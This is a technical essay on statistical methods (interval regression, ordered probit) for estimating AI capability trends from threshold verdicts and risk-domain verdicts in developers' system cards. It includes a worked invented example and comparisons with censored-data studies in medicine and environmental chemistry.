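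The midpoint also depends on how many thresholds the developer uses. When Anthropic dropped the 50% cut-off for its virology tasks, the midpoint for a score of 77% fell from 65% to 40%. An analyst who saw only the verdicts and used midpoints would record a 25-point fall between two models with identical scores.

Chemists have tried to find a better fraction of the limit, and the Swedish programme traditionally divided it by √2 instead of 2. Sköld calculates that this works somewhat better for the amount of variation most common in the programme's yearly samples, but that neither fraction is right in general. When a fixed share of the measurements is censored, both fractions make a year's average too low if the variation is small and too high if it is large. An analyst would need to know σ to choose a good fraction, and estimating σ is one of the reasons for fitting the model.

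### Standard errors that are too small

Substituted values can also make a trend look more certain than it is. In the threshold example above, the analyst enters 50% five times, so the points fit a flat line with no scatter. The software would therefore report a slope of exactly zero with a standard error of zero.

Most cases are less extreme but have the same two problems. Giving models with different scores the same substitute removes real variation from the data, and the regression gives each substitute as much weight as a measured score. The curvature of the log-likelihood measures how much weight a verdict should get. With σ at 0.5 logits and a trend value of 37%, "below 50%" carries about 35% as much information about the trend value as an exact score would. If the trend value is 20%, the verdict is almost certain in advance and carries only about 2% as much information, yet least squares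 still counts it as a full observation.

Midpoints can occasionally make the standard error too large instead of too small. This may happen when they create a false plateau, because a straight line fits the bent series badly.

Censored regression doesn't guarantee accurate standard errors either. Sköld compared a standard Tobit model with one that accounted for variation shared by all fish from the same year. Variation between years made up 40% to 93% of the total, and the Tobit model, which ignored it, gave confidence intervals that were too narrow. The same could happen with a capability trend if some of the AI models share a developer or a test procedure.

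### Does more data help?

Collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't remove the bias, because substituting a midpoint or threshold for each new verdict adds another error. Medical statisticians have shown this in simulations, where they know the true value.

Bouaziz, Lauridsen and Nuel (2018), in *Regression modelling of interval censored data based on the adaptive ridge procedure*, simulated subjects who each had two check-ups at random times. The data they analysed showed only whether an event, such as a dental complication, happened before the first check-up, between the two, or after the second. They used Cox regression to estimate how two characteristics changed the risk of the event. The first characteristic doubled the risk, so its true coefficient was ln 2, or 0.693. The table gives results for that coefficient over 500 simulated datasets of each size. The standard error here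 is the spread of the estimates across the datasets.

| Subjects | Midpoint: average error | Midpoint: standard error | Interval method: average error | Interval method: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.174 | 0.184 | +0.032 | 0.235 |
| 400 | −0.177 | 0.127 | +0.012 | 0.166 |
| 1,000 | −0.171 | 0.075 | +0.007 | 0.099 |

The midpoint estimate was about a quarter too small at every sample size, but its standard error shrank as the sample grew. The average error therefore rose from a little under one standard error with 200 subjects to more than two with 1,000, where a confidence interval around the midpoint estimate would often have missed the true value. In a second setting, where event times varied much less, using midpoints shrank the estimated effect by almost 90%.

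The same simulations also give a reason to use midpoints in small samples. The second characteristic had a weaker effect, with a true coefficient of −0.223. In the first setting, with 200 subjects, the mean squared error for this coefficient, which combines bias and variance, was 0.023 for midpoints and 0.033 for the interval method. With 1,000 subjects, it was 0.007 for midpoints and 0.006 for the interval method. A biased estimate can therefore be closer to the truth on average when data are scarce, and a capability series has far fewer than 200 models. But the analyst wouldn't know the size or direction of the bias, and the usual confidence interval wouldn't account for it.

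Webb, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On a penalised likelihood approach for joint modelling of longitudinal covariates*, simulated event times together with a measurement that doctors repeat over time. Midpoints again gave large biases in the coefficients of the two fixed characteristics (true values −0.5 and 0.5), and the confidence intervals contained the true values too rarely. For the coefficient linking the repeated measurement to the risk, midpoints did about as well as the new method. The standard errors for the path of the measurement itself were also too small, but midpoints may not be the cause, because the software used for the midpoint fits had the same fault in a separate simulation without midpoints.

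They then reanalysed a trial of 79 patients with melanoma that had spread to the brain. With their method, each standard deviation increase in tumour size was associated with 1.9 times the risk of progression. The midpoint analysis found no significant link. The choice of method therefore changed a medical conclusion, although nobody knows which answer is correct for real patients. Oddly, the methods disagreed about the one risk coefficient on which they had performed similarly in the simulation.

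The sizes of these biases don't apply to AI. In a Cox regression, the censored quantity is the time until an event, and check-ups happen at random times. In a capability trend, the censored quantity is a score, time is the explanatory variable, and the developer chooses the threshold. Bouaziz and colleagues also used midpoints only where the interval had an upper end and left right-censored cases unchanged, so an analyst who replaces "above 80%" with 90% goes further than they did. The reason the bias persists does apply to AI, because the slope-bias formula contains an average miss that doesn't change when more verdicts of the same kind are added.

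### Leaving the verdicts out

An analyst might use only the published scores and not fill in the missing ones. This works reasonably well if the decision to publish depends only on the date. For example, if a developer published every score until 2025 and none afterwards, the early scores still give an unbiased slope for those years, though a less precise one than the full series would give.

The slope becomes biased if publication depends on the score. Suppose σ is 0.5 logits and a developer prints a score only when it is above 50%. When the trend value is 38%, only unusually good models score above 50%, and the average published score is about 57% (averaging in logits). When the trend value is 73%, nearly every model scores above 50%, and the average published score is 74%. The trend has risen by 1.5 logits but the published scores have risen by only 0.77, so an analysis that leaves out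 the verdicts misses about half of the progress.

In the lindane data, leaving out the censored values did less harm than substitution. The slope stopped changing after 2008 because every later measurement was below the limit and was therefore left out. But Sköld found that removing censored values could severely bias estimates of a single year's average, even when a moderate share of the values was censored.

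Lotspeich and Alt (2025), in *Improved computational efficiency and stability when imputing censored covariates*, similarly warn that when a regression's explanatory variable is censored, dropping the incomplete cases wastes data and can give the wrong answer even in large samples, while substituting the censoring limit biases the estimates. In a capability trend, the explanatory variable is the release date, which is public and therefore not censored, so their results support the general caution but don't show how large the error would be here.

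A public database needs different rules from an analysis. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who study AI evaluation, publishes a collection of reported results called Evaluation Cards. The collection's first principle is "We do not impute." If a developer didn't publish a score, the cell stays empty. This rule is sensible for a public record because a reader who saw 25% in the cell could mistake the compiler's guess for the developer's result.

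An analyst can still use verdicts under this rule. Interval regression uses the published verdict and leaves the score cell empty. An analysis that ignored the verdict would treat "below 50%" as if the developer had reported nothing. A database could follow both the rule and the coalition's fourth principle, "Gaps are data", by leaving the score blank and storing the verdict and its threshold in a separate field.

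### When a midpoint does little harm

Midpoints work well when the interval is narrow compared with the scatter. If a band has width w, the miss can't exceed w/2 in either direction. Across many narrow bands, the misses behave like small random errors spread evenly between −w/2 and w/2. Their average is close to zero, so the slope is nearly unbiased. Their variance is w²/12, and the variance around the line becomes approximately

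σ² + w²/12.

Subtracting this extra term is called Sheppard's correction. It applies on the scale of the regression, so for a pass rate the analyst should measure w in logits.

| Published range | Width in logits | w²/12 | Extra variance if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37%, rounded to a whole percentage | 0.043 | 0.0002 | 0.06% |
| 30% to 40% | 0.442 | 0.016 | 7% |
| 50% to 80% | 1.386 | 0.160 | 64% |

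Using the midpoint is harmless for the first two ranges. As a rough rule, a band no wider than σ adds at most a twelfth to the variance, which makes the standard errors at most about 4% larger. The third range is too wide for this approximation. If the trend value is 0.2 logits, the conditional mean for the 50% to 80% zone is 0.466, but the zone's midpoint in logits is 0.693, nearly twice as far from the trend value.

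The width of the intervals relative to the scatter may also explain why midpoints perform better in some medical simulations than in others. In *On window mean survival time with interval-censored data*, Iijima, Momozaki and Ando (2025) estimated the average time that patients survive within a chosen period. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, with 100 to 400 patients. Midpoints gave nearly the same mean squared error as a method designed for intervals. In their standard setting, examinations were one-sixth of a time unit apart and the event times had a standard deviation of 1, so most intervals were narrow relative to that scatter.

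In the simulations by Bouaziz and colleagues, the gap between check-ups averaged 60 time units. A rough calculation from their settings puts the standard deviation of event times at about 31 in the first case, where using midpoints removed a quarter of the effect, and about 7 in the second, where it removed nearly all of it. The studies estimated different quantities, so interval width is unlikely to fully explain why their results differ. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, even when they are related to the explanatory variable and would distort a slope. Iijima and colleagues found that using the right-hand end of each interval, which resembles threshold imputation and always errs in the same direction, generally gave larger errors than using the midpoint.

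Few statements in system cards meet the narrow-band condition. A one-sided verdict never meets it on the logit scale, and a band near 100% may not meet it either. The range from 90% to 98% covers eight percentage points, but it is 1.69 logits wide, almost four times the width of the range from 30% to 40%.

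## How far apart are the answers on one small series of models?

The following series is invented to keep every step short enough to check by hand. A developer releases five models at equal intervals, numbered t = −2 to t = 2, and tests each once on the same evaluation. The thresholds are 50% and 80%, which Anthropic uses for its long virology tasks. The developer reports scores for two models and only a zone for each of the other three.

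| t | Published report | Centred logits |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | "below 50%" | below −0.693 |
| −1 | 42.4% | −1 |
| 0 | "50% to 80%" | −0.693 to 0.693 |
| 1 | 84.5% | 1 |
| 2 | "above 80%" | above 0.693 |

Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 84.5% on one of the virology tasks, but that is a coincidence.

The last column gives each score's distance in logits from the centre of the middle zone. The zone runs from 0 to 1.386 logits, so its centre is 0.693, or 66.7%. The analyst subtracts 0.693 from every value. For the first printed score, ln(42.4/57.6) is −0.306, which becomes −1.00. For the second, ln(84.5/15.5) is 1.696, which becomes 1.00. The subtraction leaves the slope of the series unchanged and makes the series symmetric around zero.

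### Fitting the line to the reports

The example fixes the scatter, σ, at 0.5 logits because five reports with only two exact scores are too few to estimate it well. The parameters left to estimate are the intercept α (the trend value at t = 0) and the slope β (in logits per release).

The best intercept is zero, so the trend passes through 66.7% at t = 0. The reports are symmetric, meaning that reversing the order of the releases and changing the sign of every centred score gives the same five reports. A line with an intercept of 0.1 therefore fits exactly as well as a line with the same slope and an intercept of −0.1. If a nonzero intercept were best, its negative would be equally good, and the likelihood would have either two peaks or a flat top. Ekvall and Bottai (2022), in *Concave likelihood-based regression with finite-support response variables*, prove that the log-likelihood of interval-censored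 reports is concave, which rules out two separate peaks. The two exact scores rule out a flat top, because their part of the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction.

With α at zero, each exact score is a distance of 1 − β from the line. Together they contribute

−2 × (1 − β)² / (2 × 0.5²) = −4(1 − β)²

to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The trend value at t = 2 is 2β, so the probability of "above 80%" is Φ(u), where

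u = (2β − 0.693)/0.5.

By symmetry, "below 50%" at t = −2 has the same probability. The middle report has a probability of 83% whatever the slope is, because the line always passes through zero at t = 0. The part of the log-likelihood that depends on the slope is therefore

−4(1 − β)² + 2 ln Φ(u).

Since u rises by 4 for each unit of β, the derivative is 8(1 − β) + 8φ(u)/Φ(u). Setting it to zero gives

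β = 1 + φ(u)/Φ(u).

The exact scores alone would give a slope of 1, and the verdicts add the fraction. Because u depends on β, the analyst starts from a guess and substitutes repeatedly.

| Round | β used | u | φ(u)/Φ(u) | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 2.614 | 0.0132 | 1.0132 |
| 2 | 1.0132 | 2.666 | 0.0114 | 1.0114 |
| 3 | 1.0114 | 2.660 | 0.0117 | 1.0117 |
| final | 1.0116 | 2.660 | 0.0116 | 1.0116 |

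The slope is about 1.01 logits per release, so the odds of success multiply by 2.75 each time. The verdicts hardly change the estimate, because at a slope of 1 the trend value is already 21% at t = −2 and 94% at t = 2, both well inside the reported zones.

Ordinary least squares gives a quick check. Under this line, the conditional mean is −2.029 (20.8%) for "below 50%" and 2.029 (93.8%) for "above 80%". Replacing the verdicts with these values gives a least-squares slope of (2 × 2.029 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 2.029)/10, which is again 1.01.

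An analyst can repeat the fit in R by passing the centred limits to `survreg` with the settings given earlier and `scale = 0.5`. According to R Documentation's *Regression for a Parametric Survival Model*, `survreg` fixes σ at `scale` if that value is positive and estimates σ if it is zero or less.

### The two substitutes

Midpoint imputation replaces the three verdicts with 25%, 65% and 90%. In centred logits these are −1.792, −0.074 and 1.504. The release dates average zero and their squares sum to 10, so the slope is

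(2 × 1.792 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 × 1.504)/10 = 0.86.

The intercept is −0.072, the average of the five values. It is slightly below zero because the midpoints are not symmetric on the logit scale.

For threshold imputation, the outer verdicts become 50% and 80%. The middle report has two thresholds, so the example uses the centre of the zone in logits. The slope is then

(2 × 0.693 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 × 0.693)/10 = 0.48.

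A forecaster might use these lines to estimate when the trend will reach 95%, which is 2.944 logits, or 2.251 after centring. Subtracting the intercept from 2.251 and dividing by the slope gives the date.

| Method | Slope | Growth in the odds per release | Trend reaches 95% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval regression | 1.01 | 2.75 times | t = 2.2 |
| Midpoint imputation | 0.86 | 2.36 times | t = 2.7 |
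| Threshold imputation | 0.48 | 1.61 times | t = 4.7 |

If the releases were four months apart, interval regression would put the crossing less than a month after the last release, and threshold imputation would put it ten months later than that.

The series has no true slope, so the table can't show which answer is closest to the truth. If the developer's files contained scores of exactly 25%, 65% and 90%, a fit to the full data would give 0.86. With σ at 0.5, the reports are only about 15% more probable under the interval-regression line than under the midpoint line, which is little reason to prefer it. They are six times more probable under the interval-regression line than under the threshold line, which is stronger evidence but far from conclusive.

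### What the verdicts add

The two exact scores alone give a slope of 1 with a standard error of 0.5/√2, or 0.354. The 95% interval is 1 ± 1.96 × 0.354, or 0.31 to 1.69.

To include the verdicts, the analyst can use a likelihood-ratio interval. It contains every slope whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, where 1.92 is half the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The intercept can change with the slope, but its best value is always zero by symmetry.

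The formula −4(1 − β)² + 2 ln Φ(u) equals −0.008 at the best slope, so the interval's limits are the slopes where it equals about −1.93. These are β = 0.463, where the exact scores contribute −1.153 and the verdicts −0.773, and β = 1.694, where the exact scores contribute −1.927 and the verdicts almost nothing. The interval is therefore 0.46 to 1.69.

The verdicts have raised the lower limit from 0.31 to 0.46 and left the upper limit where it was. The reason is clear from the probability of seeing both outer verdicts under different slopes:

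| Slope | Probability of both "below 50%" at t = −2 and "above 80%" at t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | over 99.9% |

A flat trend would rarely produce these verdicts, but once a trend is steep enough to make them nearly certain, a steeper one can raise their probability only slightly. Without the exact scores, the likelihood would keep rising with the slope, so the slope would have no finite estimate. To rule out steep trends, an analyst needs an upper limit on a late score or a lower limit on an early one, such as "between 80% and 95%" for the last model.

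The middle verdict gives no information about the slope in this series, because its date is the average date. But it gives about half as much information about the trend's level as an exact score would.

The three verdicts together are a weak replacement for printed scores. With them, the 95% interval for the slope is 1.23 wide. If the developer had published all five scores, the standard error of the slope would be 0.5/√10, or 0.158, and the interval would be 0.62 wide.

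Software often reports a different interval, based on the curvature at the maximum. Here the curvature is 8.995, which gives a standard error of 0.333 and an interval of 0.36 to 1.67. Because this interval has to be symmetric, it includes some slow trends that the verdicts make improbable and excludes fast trends even though the verdicts don't count against them.

Jeng and Meeker (1999), in *Comparisons of Approximate Confidence Interval Procedures for Type I Censored Data*, compared both kinds of interval in simulated life tests, which stop at a set time when some items have not yet failed. The symmetric intervals were crude unless the expected number of failures was above 50 or 100. Likelihood-ratio intervals worked much better, but were adequate only with at least 20 or 30 expected failures. A failure in a life test corresponds to an exact score, and this series has only two exact scores.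 Fixing σ makes the problem easier than theirs, but the 95% interval of 0.46 to 1.69 is still approximate.

An analyst who fitted the midpoints by ordinary least squares would estimate the scatter at 0.15 logits instead of 0.5, because the midpoints happen to lie close to a line. The 95% interval for the slope would then be 0.71 to 1.01, a quarter as wide as the likelihood-ratio interval.

### Two more strong models

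Suppose the developer releases two more models, at t = 3 and t = 4, and reports both as "above 80%". The average date is now 1, and the squared distances from it sum to 28. The midpoint slope is

(3 × 1.792 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.074 + 0 + (1 + 2 + 3) × 1.504)/28 = 0.59.

Replacing the outer values with the thresholds gives (3 × 0.693 + 2 + 6 × 0.693)/28, or 0.29.

| Method | Slope, five releases | Slope, seven releases | 95% crossing, five releases | 95% crossing, seven releases |
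|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval regression | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Midpoint imputation | 0.86 | 0.59 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Threshold imputation | 0.48 | 0.29 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

Adding the new verdict leaves the interval-regression slope unchanged to four decimal places and moves the likelihood-ratio interval only from 0.46–1.69 to 0.47–1.69. The verdict was almost certain in advance. The earlier fit already put the trend at 97.7% for t = 3 and 99.1% for t = 4, and the chance of a score of 80% or less at t = 3 was about one in 700,000.

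When the fit uses midpoints, two more successes make progress look slower and delay the forecast crossing by one and a half releases. The new 95% interval for the midpoint slope is 0.34 to 0.84, which excludes the method's earlier estimate of 0.86 from five releases. The reports are now about four times more probable under the interval-regression line than under the midpoint line, and about 100 times more probable than under the threshold line.

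Extra verdicts at the start of the series have a similar effect. If the two additional models came at t = −4 and t = −3 and were both "below 50%", the midpoint slope would be 0.61 and the threshold slope 0.29. Sköld describes real records with this pattern for PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals. In stored samples going back to the 1980s, some of these chemicals stayed below the limit for a decade or two before the first measurable value.

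A single verdict that contradicts the line, however, can outweigh much of the evidence from the exact scores. If the model at t = 3 had been reported as "below 80%", and there had been no release at t = 4, the interval-regression slope would fall from 1.01 to 0.46. This result should also make an analyst doubt that σ is 0.5, since it should almost never happen with so little scatter.

### Changing the invented numbers

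The order of the three slopes depends on the printed scores. Suppose these were 54.8% and 76.7% instead of 42.4% and 84.5%, which makes them −0.5 and 0.5 in centred logits. The equation becomes β = 0.5 + φ(u)/Φ(u), and its solution is 0.68. Midpoint imputation now gives a steeper slope than this, 0.76, while threshold imputation gives 0.38. The verdicts also raise the slope by more, 0.18 instead of 0.01.

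The fixed scatter matters too. For any σ, the equation for the original series is

β = 1 + 2σ φ(u)/Φ(u), with u = (2β − 0.693)/σ.

A σ of 0.25 gives a slope of 1.00, and a σ of 1 gives 1.20. The estimate also depends on the shape of the scatter. McDonald and Triplett (2025), who wrote a more flexible version of Stata's interval regression command, warn that the usual normal model can give the wrong answer even in large samples if the scatter is uneven or not normal. Five reports are too few to check whether the scatter is even and normal.

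Evidence from other fields suggests that the gap between methods can be large or small. In all seven of Sköld's series for the pesticide lindane, substitution gave a somewhat weaker trend than censored regression. *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring* reports a much larger gap in simulated survival data with 100 subjects. In one setting, the 95% intervals from midpoints missed the true values of two coefficients in all 200 repetitions. The intervals from the censored method contained those values 96.5% and 80.5% of the time, so that method was not fully reliable either.

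In *Censored data considerations and analytical approaches for salivary bioscience data*, by contrast, conventional and censored methods gave similar estimates for saliva measurements. Of the conventional methods, replacing undetectable values with half the detection limit generally came closest to the Tobit results. The paper still warns that substitution can bias estimates and distort confidence intervals.

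## Can a verdict on a whole risk domain be treated as a censored score?

A threshold verdict puts a limit on a number that the developer has recorded, but there is usually no such number for a verdict on a whole domain, such as biology or cyber.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, has "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2". A model with CB-1 capabilities could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, while one with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Google DeepMind's equivalent is the critical capability level (CCL), at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* lists "CCL not reached" in every domain. OpenAI's levels are High and Critical, and *Path to Astra* (2026)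 names Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

The evidence behind the Mythos 5.1 verdict comes in several different units:

| Evidence | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 benchmark |
| Virology test with images | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 |
| RNA design | above the 75th percentile of 57 people |
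| Biology experts' rating of its help, from 0 to 4 | median of 2 |
| Exercise for teams of biologists using AI | the best generalist team outscored a specialist team |

Anthropic has no formula for combining these results. It considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and it bases the CB-2 verdict mainly on weaknesses that testers described in words. The model rarely produced new ideas, accepted poor plans until someone challenged them, and sometimes misreported published findings. None of these weaknesses has a score that an analyst could treat as y*.

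The published numbers alone could support a different verdict. In the team exercise, graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', which suggests the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. With so few raters, one more opinion could noticeably change the overall assessment.

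### The case for an ordered probit

A domain verdict may still contain information that test scores lack, because experts notice failures that no test was designed to catch. Developers can also keep giving verdicts after they stop reporting a test. By May 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results from its automated AI research tasks, but it still judged whether each model had reached the capability level for AI research.

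The natural way to use such verdicts is an ordered probit, the regression that estimated its own cut-offs between income brackets in the Stata example. The analyst assumes that each model has an unobserved capability θ, which follows a trend:

θ = α + βt + ε.

The developer compares θ with two cut-points, κ₁ and κ₂, which outsiders don't know. The probabilities of the three possible verdicts are:

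P(neither level reached) = Φ((κ₁ − μ)/σ),

P(only the first level reached) = Φ((κ₂ − μ)/σ) − Φ((κ₁ − μ)/σ),

P(both levels reached) = 1 − Φ((κ₂ − μ)/σ).

These are the formulas of interval regression, except that the analyst must estimate the cut-points as well as the trend. As a result, θ has no units. Suppose the trend is −1 + t, σ is 1 and the cut-points are 0 and 2. At t = 1, the three probabilities are 50%, 47.7% and 2.3%. If the trend is 40 + 10t, σ is 10 and the cut-points are 50 and 70, the probabilities are the same at every date, so the analyst cannot tell from any number of verdicts whether capability grows by 1 or by 10 a year.

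In both versions, the trend crosses the cut-points at t = 1 and t = 3. An ordered probit can therefore estimate when a typical model would receive each verdict, but not how many percentage points or logits models gain each year.

Even with dates, the slope can't be estimated unless the verdicts vary. If every model in a series is below the level, any slope fits the verdicts as long as the cut-point is set high enough. If the first three models are below the level and the next three are above it, the slope has no finite estimate, because a steeper line always fits better. The analyst learns only that the crossing came between the third model and the fourth.

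### One verdict, several abilities

The ordered probit assumes that a single capability determines the verdict, but the definitions often combine several. According to OpenAI, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal. A verdict of "not Critical" therefore puts an upper limit on both abilities. If the verdict is "Critical", at least one ability is above its cut-point, but we can't tell which, so we have no lower limit for either ability alone.

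CB-2, by contrast, requires that a team using the model be able to complete the whole process, from designing an agent to dispersing it, so one missing step is enough for "not reached". If a model had an independent 80% chance of replacing an expert at each of four steps, it would replace experts at all four only 41% of the time. The model could improve greatly at three steps without changing the verdict.

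Google's cyber verdict also shows that one score may not determine the outcome. Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 out of 12 on the hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. But in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, Google relies on the model's score of 0 out of 13 on the newer set to conclude that it remained below the CCL.

### A pass and a fail are not opposites

A fail on a rule-out evaluation is much more informative about the risk domain than a pass. The relation between a test and a domain therefore lacks the symmetry that "above" and "below" have in a threshold verdict.

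Suppose a model with a dangerous capability passes a rule-out test 99% of the time, and a model without it passes 60% of the time. Before the test, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability. A fail lowers this to about 0.3%, but a pass raises it only to 15%. Coding the pass as "capability above the cut-point" would treat a 15% chance as a certainty.

Claude Opus 4.5's scores had roughly reached Anthropic's rule-out thresholds for AI R&D-4, the level at which a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic still judged that the model was below this level, partly because none of 18 surveyed employees thought it could do the job. An analyst who had inferred the domain verdict from the test results would have put the model on the wrong side of the AI R&D-4 threshold.

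The survey is limited evidence. If one in ten employees had believed that Opus 4.5 could do the job, a random sample of 18 would still have included none of them 15% of the time. The 18 surveyed were some of the model's heaviest users, not a random sample. Their experience makes their views more valuable, but a standard error is hard to derive from those views. Anthropic also drew on general impressions of how the model handled long, complex work, which outsiders can't inspect.

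A rule-in evaluation has the opposite asymmetry, because passing it is informative but failing it may not be. Even then, Anthropic says its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer consider all the evidence before deciding whether the model has reached the level.

### Verdicts given as a precaution

Some domain verdicts describe how a developer has decided to treat a model rather than what it believes about the model. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card states that the model has CB-1 capabilities. But in the detailed section, Anthropic says that it is difficult to be fully confident about this and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having these capabilities. An analyst who read only the summary would record a firmer judgement than Anthropic made.

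OpenAI similarly refers to the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity, wording that could also apply to a model below the High level. But it says it believes Astra meets the Critical threshold, which is a claim about what Astra can do.

Google has a separate category for cases where it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, the company discloses these cases and applies safeguards accordingly. It also includes a safety margin to allow for limits in its tests and in its understanding of the threats.

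To see the effect of such a margin, suppose a developer estimates θ with standard error s and rules out a level only when the estimate is at least 1.645s below the cut-point κ. If σ is 1 and s is 0.5, the margin is 0.82, and any estimate that is not at least that far below κ leads to "cannot rule out". If s doubles, the margin doubles to 1.64. A model could therefore move from "ruled out" to "cannot rule out" because the tests became less informative, without any gain in capability.

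This may already be happening. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic says that ruling out its next levels is becoming harder, partly because the model scored high on the rule-out tests. For biology, much of its doubt came from a poor understanding of the threat. The level concerned whether a model could raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one, and Anthropic had limited information about what second-tier programmes lack. In ordered probit terms, Anthropic was unsure where its own cut-point lay.

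More evidence can change a verdict in either direction. Google at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical level, then said after more tests that it did. An analyst should use the latest verdict on each model and not count the earlier one as a second observation.

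Inferring a verdict from a model's safeguards is also risky. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than it gave Claude Opus 5, although it assigned neither model to CB-2.

### Levels that move

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not. In an ordered probit with fixed cut-points, this difference would count as evidence of falling capability.

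The framework changed between the two verdicts. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that Google sharpened its CCL definitions to focus on the most serious threats. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* describes the new version as better matched to real-world harm. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, with a notable gain over Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA. Scores on a virology test did not change significantly. The verdict therefore probably reversed more because the cut-point moved than because the models differed.

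Flynn and colleagues also describe an April 2026 update that added "tracked capability levels" for less extreme risks in some domains. This change is easier to handle. If a new level sits below an existing CCL, an older verdict of "CCL not reached" covers both categories below the CCL. Its probability is still Φ((κ − μ)/σ), where κ is the cut-point for the CCL, provided that the CCL hasn't moved.

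Anthropic's levels have changed too:

| Domain | Earlier definition | Later definition |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical and biological weapons | significantly help a threat actor cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | replace scarce experts in developing weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 |
| AI research | automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress |

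In the first row, the new definition requires more help from the model but less damage from the weapon, so it isn't obvious whether the level went up or down. Anthropic regards the change as a clarification and believes its earlier arguments for "not crossed" would still hold. An analyst who accepts this can use one cut-point for those verdicts under both wordings.

In the second row, replacing the whole research staff is much harder than replacing an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.5 was below the entry-level threshold and Mythos 5.1 is below the whole-staff threshold, but Mythos 5.1 could be above the entry-level one. Using one cut-point for both models would hide any such progress.

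Estimating a separate cut-point for each version avoids this error but leaves less information for estimating the trend. If a new version has only one verdict, the regression can fit that verdict by moving the new cut-point, so the verdict adds nothing to the estimate of the trend. A developer could help by judging at least one older model under both versions, which would show how far the level had moved relative to that model.

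### Verdicts that compare two models

In 2026, Anthropic often assessed a new model by comparing it with a stronger one. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. Because it had already judged Mythos Preview to be below CB-2, it reached the same verdict for Opus 4.8 without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. It also carried over its conclusion on AI research. Similar comparisons appear in its cards for Claude Sonnet 5 in June and Opus 5 in July.

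Such a comparison is an order constraint. It says that θ for one model is no higher than θ for another, without giving either value. If both models vary independently around the trend, the probability that the newer one is weaker is

Φ(−βd/(σ√2)),

where d is the time between their releases. Suppose capability rises by 1 unit a year and σ is 0.5. The newer model will be weaker 41% of the time if the releases are two months apart, but only 8% of the time if they are a year apart. A comparison between two models released close together is therefore weak evidence about the slope.

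The comparison may also reflect a company's product range more than its progress. Opus 4.8 was an upgrade to Opus 4.7, while Mythos Preview belonged to a more capable class. It makes sense to leave Opus 4.8 out of an analysis of the frontier, as Anthropic does when it calculates its own frontier trend.

Verdicts based on comparisons also share errors. If three assessments each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If the second and third verdicts just repeat the first, that chance is 10%. An ordinary ordered probit treats the assessments as independent and multiplies their probabilities, so it understates the uncertainty.

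The analyst can enter the verdict that Mythos Preview is below CB-2 and the constraint that Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview. Together these imply that Opus 4.8 is also below CB-2, so entering that verdict separately would count the same evidence twice. If the verdict on Mythos Preview later turns out to be wrong, the analyst has only one entry to correct.

A comparison of overall capability doesn't hold on every test. On the RNA prediction task, Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Anthropic argues that a designer would make only the most promising sequences, so it also measured how well each model ranked the top 5%. There Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. The argument is reasonable, but it means the overall ranking depends on a judgement about which score matters. A constraint that places Mythos Preview above Opus 4.8 would be false in a trend for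 the original RNA score.

If the developer publishes a numerical index of overall capability, an analyst can use it instead of the comparison. Anthropic gives Opus 4.8 a score of 155.5 on its index, between 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. These scores are comparable because they come from the same 11 evaluations. Anthropic's later score of 161.98 for Mythos 5.1 comes from 46 evaluations, so an analyst should check that it is on the same scale before combining it with the earlier scores.

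### When a domain verdict can enter a model

A trend for a test score shouldn't include a domain verdict unless the developer defines the level as a numerical cut-off on that test alone. In that case, the statement is a threshold verdict.

A domain verdict can be included in an ordered probit with unknown cut-points if it states what the developer believes the model can do, comes from a separate assessment of that model, and uses the same definition of the level as the other verdicts that share its cut-point. The analyst should fit each developer and domain separately, because one company's "Critical" level need not match another's "Critical Capability Level" (CCL).

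| Statement | Form in the ordered probit |
|---|---|
| "level not reached", after a full assessment | below the cut-point for that version of the framework |
| "meets the threshold" | above that cut-point |
| "cannot rule out" or "treated as" | missing |
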